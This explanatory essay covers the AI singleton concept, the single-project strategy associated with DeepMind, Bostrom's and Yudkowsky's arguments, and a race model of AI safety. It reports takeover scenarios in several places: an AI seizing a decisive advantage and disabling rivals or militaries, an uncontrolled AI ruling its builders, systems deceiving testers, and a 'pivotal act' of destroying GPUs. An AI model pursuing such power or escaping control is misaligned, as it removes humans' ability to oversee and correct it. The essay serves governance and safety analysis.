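# One AI project in control: the singleton idea, the case for and against expecting it, and its effect on safety strategy

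## What a singleton is, and how one AI project could become one

Some of the people who built the modern AI industry believed that a single project would, or at least should, create the first machine far more intelligent than humans and then keep control of it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, is the longest-documented case. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, reported that Hassabis saw a "singleton" scenario as the best chance of safe AI and imagined elite scientists working towards it in a secluded research centre. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, describes the hope of bringing the best developers into a single team, which people sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project.

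In that usage, a singleton is little more than a team without competitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, meant something much larger, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A team without competitors can still answer to a government, a court or a foreign army, so the smaller idea needs its own name. The single-project assumption is the expectation that only one AI project will be at the frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time) when someone builds the decisive systems. A person can expect either a single project or a singleton without expecting the other.

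### Bostrom's definition

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He wrote that such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

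A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to challenge it. Any number of singletons could exist in the universe at once, though, if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of possible singletons are deliberately varied. They include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Another is a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. He also allowed for singletons with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together make up the "agency".

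Another of Bostrom's examples is a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might tell its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow it and can check who complies, outsiders lose by staying out, so they join out of self-interest. If the code then spreads to everyone, and prescribes enough to coordinate action across world society, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton. The EA Forum's entry on the term states the condition loosely, saying that humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

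A singleton therefore need not be an AI, a company or a tyranny, and it need not be uniform. Bostrom wrote that it could resemble a liberal democracy internally, with many independent people pursuing their own goals, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide what it does. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable from day to day, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security and otherwise leaving people alone. At the other extreme, LessWrong's *Singleton*, a short encyclopedic entry, notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy the one that existed when it came to power.

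The concept covers both a world dictatorship and a shared moral code, which have very little in common for the people living under them. Bostrom grouped them together because every singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had acted together. He thought that an intelligent species with this ability might develop very differently over the long run from a species without it. This is a reasonable justification for using the concept to ask where a civilisation is heading, but the concept is less useful for judging whether a particular singleton would be tolerable. Bostrom said plainly that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

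### The case for a good singleton and the danger of a bad one

Bostrom favours only singletons "of a good type". He argues that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve four coordination problems.

The most familiar example is the arms race. Each state arms because it cannot rely on the others to refrain, and all of them are poorer for it even if no war follows. With powerful enough weapons, a war could end in extinction. The argument predates serious concern about AI. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts how two American foreign-policy realists, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. Neither could explain how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it. In AI, the corresponding worry is the race dynamic, in which each rival is under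 pressure to cut precautions because slowing down alone would give another the lead.

A second race might take place in space. The economist Robin Hanson built a model in which competing colonisers, with no singleton to restrain them, use up the "cosmic commons", the universe's unowned resources. A singleton could control the pace of colonisation and divide the territory.

Bostrom's argument from extreme inequality is the most awkward for anyone who wants one AI project to win. He described a state, an elite group or an individual who gains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. He granted that the winner might well form a singleton in the process, but argued that a singleton established beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally. He was therefore defending a singleton set up in advance,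 partly to protect against the private victory that a single AI project might achieve.

The remaining problem is that evolutionary competition favours whatever survives and multiplies, and Bostrom saw no firm reason to think this always leads in a desirable direction. Over a long period, it could produce a population nobody would have chosen. A singleton could intervene by changing which traits succeed.

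On the other side, the main danger is that the singleton turns out bad. Bostrom listed several ways in which the existence of other states can help correct a bad one. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Others may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and technology developed abroad may filter in. The sight of more flourishing societies may encourage reformers or revolutionaries at home. A bad singleton would have no other states around it, so none of these corrections would operate, and the whole civilisation would go wrong together. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within its borders, but a bad one would have little reason to preserve a source of opposition.

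Bostrom also described two lesser drawbacks. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and their design would determine whether the gains from coordination outweighed the inefficiency. The transition could also be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to impose a singleton by force on opponents who still had significant power. He added that trying to prevent a singleton could be costly and risky too.

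Bostrom thought a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. The benefits of a good singleton would then be secure, but a mistake in choosing one would be impossible to undo.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He regarded this as an open question but thought it more likely true than not.

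One of his reasons was that human beings have organised themselves on an ever larger scale, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to regional alliances and international institutions, and extending that trend leads to a single order. Another was that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication and AI could all make central control easier. He also expected political support to grow if the coordination problems became more pressing, particularly after a catastrophe, and noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations each came out of a world war. Finally, a single agency might make a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building materials and machines molecule by molecule) and use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

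He also named forces working against a singleton. Wider use of cryptography could frustrate any singleton that relied on strong central control, and "enlightened resistance" might prevent one from forming if the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

The historical argument is the weakest of these. The last stages of the trend differ in kind from the earlier ones. A nation state can tax its provinces and put down their revolts, but the United Nations has neither power over its larger members. Judged by Bostrom's own two powers, the trend has so far stopped at the state. The hypothesis also has no date and allows many routes besides an AI breakthrough, so a reader could accept it and still expect several AI companies to remain level with one another for decades.

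### The vocabulary of *Superintelligence*

In 2005 Bostrom treated AI as one of several possible routes to a singleton. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made AI the main focus and supplied most of the terms used in the later debate.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all fields. The transition from AGI to superintelligence is called the takeoff. Bostrom classed a takeoff as fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A quick takeoff would probably involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so progress accelerates.

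A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination if it chose to. The lead may combine technology with other advantages. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a more exact test, under which the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The leader would fail this test if an opponent had even one missile submarine that the leader could neither find nor stop.

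The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, a world in which several independent powers hold advanced AI and none can overrule the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, notes that such a world might arise by itself or because people arranged it for safety. The book says less about multipolar outcomes than about singletons, but the post warns against taking this as a consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important. Hanson, for one, argued that multipolar outcomes were more likely. A multipolar world may also not last. In *Scenarios and branch points*, treaties hold AI systems back before any of them gains a decisive advantage, but a later shift of power could still produce a singleton.

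### Three claims that people run together

The story in which one AI project becomes a singleton contains three separate predictions: one project leads the others, its lead becomes decisive, and it uses that lead to form a singleton. KatjaGrace (2014), summarising the relevant chapter for the same reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, followed Bostrom in separating the question of whether a project will attain a decisive strategic advantage from the question of whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton.

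Some project is nearly always ahead of the others. In the historical cases Bostrom examined, the leading project was typically between a few months and a few years ahead of its followers. The single-project assumption is stronger than the claim that one project leads, because it requires the followers to be so far behind that they do not matter.

The leading AI project may not have a decisive advantage. If one country built a superintelligence two years before anyone else, but a rival had a nuclear arsenal it could credibly threaten to use, the leader might be richer and better at almost everything, yet it could not dictate terms without risking its own cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation to provide a decisive military advantage. The paper adds that military advantage is relative, so the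 leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive edge if advanced AI spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Bostrom still took the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously because a short takeoff could turn a small gap in time into a very large gap in ability.

The leader may also have good reason not to keep its invention to itself. KatjaGrace gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who could have seen it as a way to improve himself rapidly and gain power, but would probably have been wrong to hoard it for that purpose. She doubted that AI projects would have much of a strategic choice between selling their systems and hoarding them, because circumstances would probably make one option obviously better.

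Even a decisive lead may go unused, and the standard example is the American nuclear monopoly. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, describes the options Americans discussed in between. One was to build up the arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union and, if necessary, destroy its capacity to make a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann was a prominent advocate of preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported it at times.

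The gentler course was the Baruch Plan of 1946, one of many proposals for international control examined in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). It would have placed nuclear capacity under a United Nations agency and removed the Security Council permanent members' veto in nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the Western side could easily outvote him, and the plan collapsed. The United States neither launched a strike nor built a world government, and its nuclear monopoly ended.

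That lead may never have been decisive, in which case the example proves less. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post argued that the Soviet Union had survived losing vast territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that the destruction of a few cities would not have crippled it. On that view, the monopoly never gave the United States a decisive lead, so it is not evidence about restraint. KatjaGrace thought American domination was plausible, but said that any small group within the country would have struggled to achieve it.

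Bostrom used the case to argue that an AI might act where a state had held back. States are averse to risk and will seldom stake all their territory for a chance to gain a little more, but an AI might accept that gamble. Human movements also fear betrayal and division, which a single coherent system need not face. And a first strike on Soviet cities would have killed a huge number of people and been a grave moral wrong, while a superintelligence might disarm its opponents without killing anyone.

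The usual restraints might be missing for these reasons, but an AI would still need a motive to seek power. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that AI systems would not necessarily want power over the world, even though power could help them reach their goals.

The people in charge of a project with a decisive advantage could also choose to give up that advantage, in which case the project would not form a singleton. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists what the first project to build a superintelligence might quickly be able to do, including automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, raising its own army and disarming every other military power without bloodshed. The essay describes this list as speculative. It also considers a project that hands power back, either by giving the trained parameters of its models to political leaders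 or by making the models open-weight, which means publishing the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the models.

A project might also stop short of becoming a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an actor using a decisive advantage to halt every other AI programme, by threats or military action. If that actor left taxes, borders and law to existing governments, it would have secured its supremacy but only part of the control that Bostrom's definition requires.

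The people who run an AI project may not be the ones who decide what the AI does. KatjaGrace distinguished how many people work on a project from how many control it, and both from who directs the finished system. A project with thousands of staff could leave power with a few executives or a government ministry. If the staff failed to control the AI, a singleton might still form, with the AI itself ruling everyone, including the people who built it.

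### Commercial monopoly and state-run projects

A company could supply all the advanced AI in the world and still be far from a singleton. Its customers would use their copies of the system for their own ends, and governments would continue to tax and regulate the company. KatjaGrace argued more generally that AI could surpass humanity's combined abilities without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different instances of it. She thought this was the usual result of technological development.

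Great wealth may even make a firm more vulnerable. In a comment on the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that an economically dominant firm was considerably more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to begin taking the world's resources without serious consequences.

A state could take charge of the leading project by confiscating it. According to KatjaGrace's summary, Bostrom expected that large powers which foresaw an intelligence explosion might want to monitor AI projects or take them over, although a small project that had been secret from the start could escape their notice. State ownership would settle who directs the work within one country, but would not give that country control over any other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers, and opposes, a US national project that races to superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic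 advantage. The questions it lists as unanswered include how intelligent the system would have to be, whether cyberattacks or mass persuasion would be enough to establish control, and whether other countries could retaliate. Until such a project had overcome those countries, it would be a national weapons programme in a multipolar world.

Private and public control can also be combined. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) outlined a model in which one or more corporations develop AGI under a government-defined framework, with shareholders in many countries and safeguards against expropriation. Others had called for a Manhattan Project or a new international organisation. Bostrom described his model as close to the status quo and offered it for comparison, though he was not strongly convinced that it was the best. Because the model allows for just one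 corporation, a single company could be alone at the frontier, but it would be subject to a government and would not control other governments.

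## The view that one careful project should build it alone

Most people who have wanted a single AI project wanted it for the sake of caution. Mallaby describes the research centre Hassabis imagined as a combination of the secret camp in New Mexico where physicists designed the atomic bomb and the hidden space station in *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a gifted boy who saves humanity from aliens. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, a 2026 podcast interview, Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis asked him to read the novel before one of their first meetings and said he identified with its hero.

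The comparison with the bomb goes back to DeepMind's beginnings. Hassabis alluded to the Manhattan Project as he began to bring researchers together, according to UnHerd's *Demis Hassabis* (2026). At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said Hassabis liked to point out that DeepMind's first London office stood beside the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Mallaby's retelling, Hassabis found the spot perfect "because we are the new Manhattan Project".

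Hassabis has also said, according to Financial Express, that he would have liked the best scientists to collaborate on the last stages of AGI in a "CERN-like effort", referring to the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Los Alamos worked in secret for an army, while CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Both models put most of the people able to do the work on a single team.

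### Why being alone might be safer

A lone project would have no competitors to race. If its engineers discovered during testing that a new system deceived them, they could spend months looking for the cause, discard the system or wait for the science to improve without being overtaken.

Hassabis wanted scientists to understand each step towards AGI before they took the next, and he accepted that this might take one or two decades longer. People who might have benefited from advanced AI would have to wait for it, but his answer was that specialised systems can deliver many of the benefits early, as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has already done. Financial Express reports that he imagined many such systems producing cancer treatments, energy sources and new materials while the general system stayed in the laboratory.

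A single project should also find it easier to keep secrets. A thief who copies a model's trained parameters has the finished product of the research, and if five labs have similar models, the thief only needs to breach the least secure one. Rival labs also lose knowledge when their staff move. Mallaby told Ferriss that start-up regions succeed by circulating money, people and ideas in new combinations, which helps invention but makes secrets harder to keep. When Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist, he took his expertise with him, although Google had tried hard to keep him.

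The Manhattan Project gives these arguments less support than its admirers might expect. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, surrendered in May 1945, but the work did not slow down, and the scientists tested their bomb in July. The war with Japan gave the American government another reason to continue, so the case is not a clean test, but it suggests that a project can keep its pace after its competitor has gone. Even without a rival, scientists can feel an urge to solve a technical problem whatever the consequences. UnHerd notes that Mallaby treats J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, as a parable about that urge.

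### How DeepMind's plan ended

Elon Musk learned about DeepMind's ambitions from Hassabis and tried to buy the company. Hassabis turned him down, pointing out that Musk had no serious computing power at the time, and sold to Google in early 2014. The following year, Musk and Sam Altman set up OpenAI as a competitor. They argued that a profit-making company such as Google should not control AI, and that a new lab should develop it openly for everyone.

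Mallaby writes that believers in the singleton vision saw OpenAI's founding as the biblical Fall. Hassabis also had a more personal reason for anger. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In Mallaby's account, they then used this information to double-cross Hassabis.

DeepMind's plan depended on other capable people agreeing that DeepMind was the right place for the work. OpenAI's founders used the same fear of dangerous AI to argue for a second lab, because they did not trust Google, which owned DeepMind. After OpenAI was founded in 2015, a single project could come about only if DeepMind stayed so far ahead that OpenAI did not matter.

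For several years it seemed possible that one careful project could build AGI alone. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind was well ahead and not very worried until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hassabis then told him "this is war" and complained that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's front lawn. *The God Machine*, a Hidden Forces podcast episode with Mallaby, says the release ended what hope remained that one safety-minded lab would develop AGI on behalf of humanity.

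ChatGPT also removed much of the incentive for slow release. Mallaby reports that OpenAI launched it hastily after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, was about to release something similar. Google then merged its two AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, to catch up.

Hassabis himself has since conceded that keeping AI in the laboratory would have had drawbacks. He told the journalist Cleo Abram, in remarks reported by Financial Express, that developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have stress-tested them. He also thought it better for society to adjust to AI gradually than to face it as a single shock. DeepMind had systems equivalent to ChatGPT before ChatGPT's release, but its researchers were so aware of the flaws that they did not realise how useful people would find the systems. A secluded team would have had more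 time for testing but far fewer testers, and might have overlooked that usefulness for years.

### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the intuition about rivals into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety.

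A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

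The maximum μ determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners, relative to the gap in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as many points as that entire gap. When μ is 5, it gains only a fifth as many points as the gap, so skill usually decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three different states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

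Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, multiplied by the team's 1/*n* chance of being the winner. The gain and the cost balance when

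*s* = μ / (*en*)

with *s* stopping at 1 if the formula gives more. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*.

If *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, then with two teams *s* is 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, so both take full precautions and there is no disaster. With five teams, *s* is 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to its maximum of 1, the probability is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

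If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/*K*, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1, again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take greater risks, but the most capable team always wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) when μ is below *K*, and *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

When every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters. The best team sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, capped at 1, because at that level the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is below *e*. When μ is at least *e*, the formula is the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

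With enmity at 0.5, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. When μ is 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. In this case, only a team that knows it is weak takes risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

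Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Whether they are safer knowing everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other conditions. In the table, knowing everyone's is safer when μ is 1 and more dangerous when μ is 5. Secrecy between labs might therefore reduce the danger in some races, though Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can also make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

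The case of full knowledge also shows why a lead might matter more than the number of competitors. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes every precaution, while one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. Two evenly matched teams can therefore be more dangerous than five teams with one far in front. This supports the hope that DeepMind could still work carefully after 2015 if OpenAI stayed a long way behind.

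In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research resembled the case in which no team knew its own capability or anyone else's, because no one knew how hard the problem was. The industry has since moved closer to full knowledge. Hassabis estimates that the public now uses systems perhaps three to six months behind those in the labs, and Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026 that the leading models were extremely close and could change places within three months. In the model, a well-informed race with a small gap at the top is dangerous. But nobody has measured enmity or μ for the real industry, so the model's percentages show only whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

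Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest lowering enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Lowering enmity could reduce the danger even if every lab remained independent.

### What the model leaves out

The model is deliberately simple. Armstrong and colleagues mention that one could add uncertain information about capabilities, varying levels of enmity between teams, or a race that unfolds gradually. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader proposed adding a government regulator. Another comment there suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system effective in the real world. If so, being careful would sometimes make a team faster, and the model's rule of subtracting safety from capability would be wrong for those precautions.

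The model's most important simplification for the single-project view is that any team can have total safety if it gives up enough speed. A lone team has no one to beat, so it would choose *s* = 1 and avoid disaster, but only because the model defines *s* = 1 as safe. The result shows that competition can take away a developer's reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that a careful developer would know how to make the system safe. Hassabis's remark about needing millions of testers suggests that good intentions and extra years might not be enough.

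The model also assigns a successful AI the same value to its owner however the owner uses it, so it cannot represent a winner that builds a safe system and then abuses the resulting power. It doesn't show how five hostile teams could become one, because it fixes the number of teams from the start. Advocates of a single project have proposed three ways to get from several teams to one: force, a promise to stand aside, and a treaty.

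### Stopping the others by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the first project to build AGI would have to act before others caught up. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he used "pivotal act" to mean a large task, done with the help of an AGI, that prevents other people from building an AGI that destroys the world.

Yudkowsky argued that many groups would eventually be able to build AGI, because computing hardware is widespread and methods improve. A project that built AGI but refrained from using it would gain only a short delay before less careful groups followed. The leader would therefore need an AI powerful enough to stop them. His usual example was a system that destroyed all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, although he said that this was not what he would actually want anyone to do.

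Yudkowsky thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to perform the act. The plan would require the project to trust its first very powerful system with a task of enormous consequence, despite having little experience of controlling such systems and little time to gain any.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that the intention would do harm long before anyone could carry it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, also from 2022, he argued that a lab planning to disable other people's hardware by force gives those people reason to fear it and race against it. He also argued that such a plan damages trust within the lab, because its members must wonder what else their colleagues would be willing to do. Critch preferred that institutions outside the lab decide on and enforce any restrictions, with AI developers helping to make the case for them.

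In the race model, his objection implies that the plan to end the race could make it more dangerous while it lasts. A rival that expects the winner to shut it down will see the winner's success as closer to a disaster, so enmity, *e*, rises. In the five-team example in which no team knows its own or any other team's capability and μ is 1, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increased the risk from 60 to 80 per cent.

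Yudkowsky could reply that the alternative is worse if governments will not act and a careless group will eventually build the system. Critch's answer depends on public institutions being able to act in time, which is hard to establish in advance. MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with the pivotal act, has since moved towards government action itself. In a January 2024 strategy update, it said that technical research on controlling AI was very unlikely to succeed in time. It turned its main effort to policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to stop all projects, including the most careful one, from progressing towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI's governance researchers wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

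### Promising to stand aside

OpenAI offered a peaceful way to reduce the number of competitors. In its Charter, published in April 2018, it worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

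Such a promise could help by removing one competitor when the pressure was greatest. The leading project would also know in advance that it could slow down without losing its place to OpenAI. In the model's terms, a team willing to help a rival succeed has low enmity.

However, the clause left OpenAI to decide whether the other project shared its values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was to AGI. OpenAI would be judging a competitor, and its own investors and employees would stand to lose if it stepped aside. The Charter named no outside body that could declare the condition met.

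In practice, OpenAI has kept competing. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google DeepMind had overtaken OpenAI within two and a half years of Google merging its labs, and that Anthropic's Claude was probably the best model at the time. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have leaders who talk seriously about safety. OpenAI had just announced it was raising $120 billion.

None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise. A rival can have a better model on the market without having a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and it is hard to say which project OpenAI should assist when the lead changes every few months. But a clause this hard to trigger in a close race is of little help in the situation OpenAI wrote it for. Mallaby told Ferriss that one lab leader, whom he did not name, expected AI to be writing its own successors by 2028. If that leader is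 right, the labs are already within the Charter's two-year window and are still competing.

### One joint international project

Governments could instead combine their efforts in a single project. Hassabis's CERN comparison is the best-known version of this idea. If several countries own the project together, none needs to fear that another will win. But Stalin opposed the Baruch Plan despite its offer of shared control, because he expected to be outvoted.

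CERN itself had an easier task. Particle physicists in different countries wanted access to machines that were too expensive for any one country, and the results had little immediate commercial or military value. Unlike CERN, a single AGI project would have to close other laboratories, because a rival company or army could otherwise continue the race.

*Multinational AGI Consortium*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, deals with this requirement directly by proposing a consortium, known as MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development but let companies build narrower systems. The consortium would be highly secure, concentrate on safety and share the benefits among its members. The proposal fits Hassabis's picture of a quiet laboratory surrounded by useful specialised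 AI. But Hausenloy and his co-authors say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or how legislators should enforce it.

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a precedent. Intelsat was the international organisation that built and owned a global system of communications satellites. The United States led its creation in 1964. Member countries received votes in proportion to the money they contributed, and the United States began with a majority. MacAskill and Hadshar argued that Intelsat is a better guide than CERN or the Manhattan Project because companies will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

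Intelsat shows that a leading power can persuade its allies to join a shared project by giving them a stake in it. The precedent is less encouraging for rivals, since the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but two AGI projects on opposite sides of a cold war would restore the race that the joint project was supposed to end.

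Forethought's 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also questions whether merging projects within one bloc would help. It accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western labs, but warns that the merger might alarm China and intensify the international race. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer places to defend and could receive more government protection, but would attract more determined spies. The essay tentatively opposes centralisation, mainly because so much power in one place might invite abuse.

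### Who chooses the project, and why the others would stop

Each of these plans requires someone to decide which project is the careful one, and the developers' own statements are little help. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. DeepMind's founders believed theirs was the right team, and OpenAI's founders thought Google could not be trusted with the technology. Both groups could be sincere, but if every lab considers itself the responsible one, the belief that a responsible lab should build AGI alone gives each a reason to continue.

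A government could reduce the companies on its own territory to one project by merging them, licensing one or closing the others. It has no such power abroad, so foreign governments would have to accept the choice, and their willingness to do so depends on what they think the winner will get. The lab leader who spoke to Mallaby expected the first project whose AI could improve itself to win the race immediately. Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to want a single careful project, but an equally strong reason not to let someone else run it. Mallaby doubted the prediction, because a country would still need time to put the AI to use across its economy and armed forces. If he is right, a government that stood aside would lose less, but the danger from having several projects would also be less immediate.

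Rivals might stand aside if they received something in return. Mallaby reminded Ferriss of the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, which let countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they accepted inspections. He believes the United States and China could cooperate in a similar way to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists. American officials had told him that China did not care about AI safety, but when he visited in March 2026, people in universities and large companies raised the subject without prompting. He acknowledged the officials' reply that such people may not speak for their government.

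That bargain limited the number of nuclear powers but did not reduce it to one. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to keep the bomb from others because neither had to give up its own. The cooperation that Mallaby proposes is similar, since he expects both of the countries involved to have powerful AI. If AI follows the nuclear precedent, negotiation might bring five serious projects down to two, which would still be in a race. In the race model, with μ at 1 and every capability known, that reduction lowers the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent.

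## The view that a small lead becomes decisive

Some people expect one project to end up alone at the frontier even without force, promises or treaties. They think that in the late stages of AI development, progress will speed up so sharply that a project slightly ahead of its rivals will leave them far behind, whether or not its staff want that.

### Comparing the gap with the takeoff

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the gap between the leading project and its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader finishes before the rival begins. In earlier technological races he found gaps of months or years, including one of less than four months between Sputnik and the first American satellite. A takeoff lasting days would end well within any of these gaps. A takeoff lasting decades would give many projects time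 to catch up, and either outcome is possible if it lasts months or a few years.

For the uncertain middle case, Bostrom introduced the "crossover", the point after which an AI system's own work contributes more to its improvement than the work of everyone else. He imagined a leader that takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. The leader would reach strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reached the crossover. Bostrom thought the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its competitors.

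The example depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the rival were three months behind, about the gap Mallaby gives for the top labs, it would reach the crossover just as the leader finished. If it were one month behind, both systems would be improving themselves at the same time for two months.

Bostrom expected progress to speed up around the crossover. He modelled a system's rate of improvement as "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past the crossover, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. In 2014 nobody had a good measurement of recalcitrance.

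That left the question of whether the leader would use its advantage. Bostrom gave several reasons for expecting an AI to be bolder than a state, including that a human organisation might hold back because it could not be sure its advantage was real.

### Yudkowsky and the chain reaction

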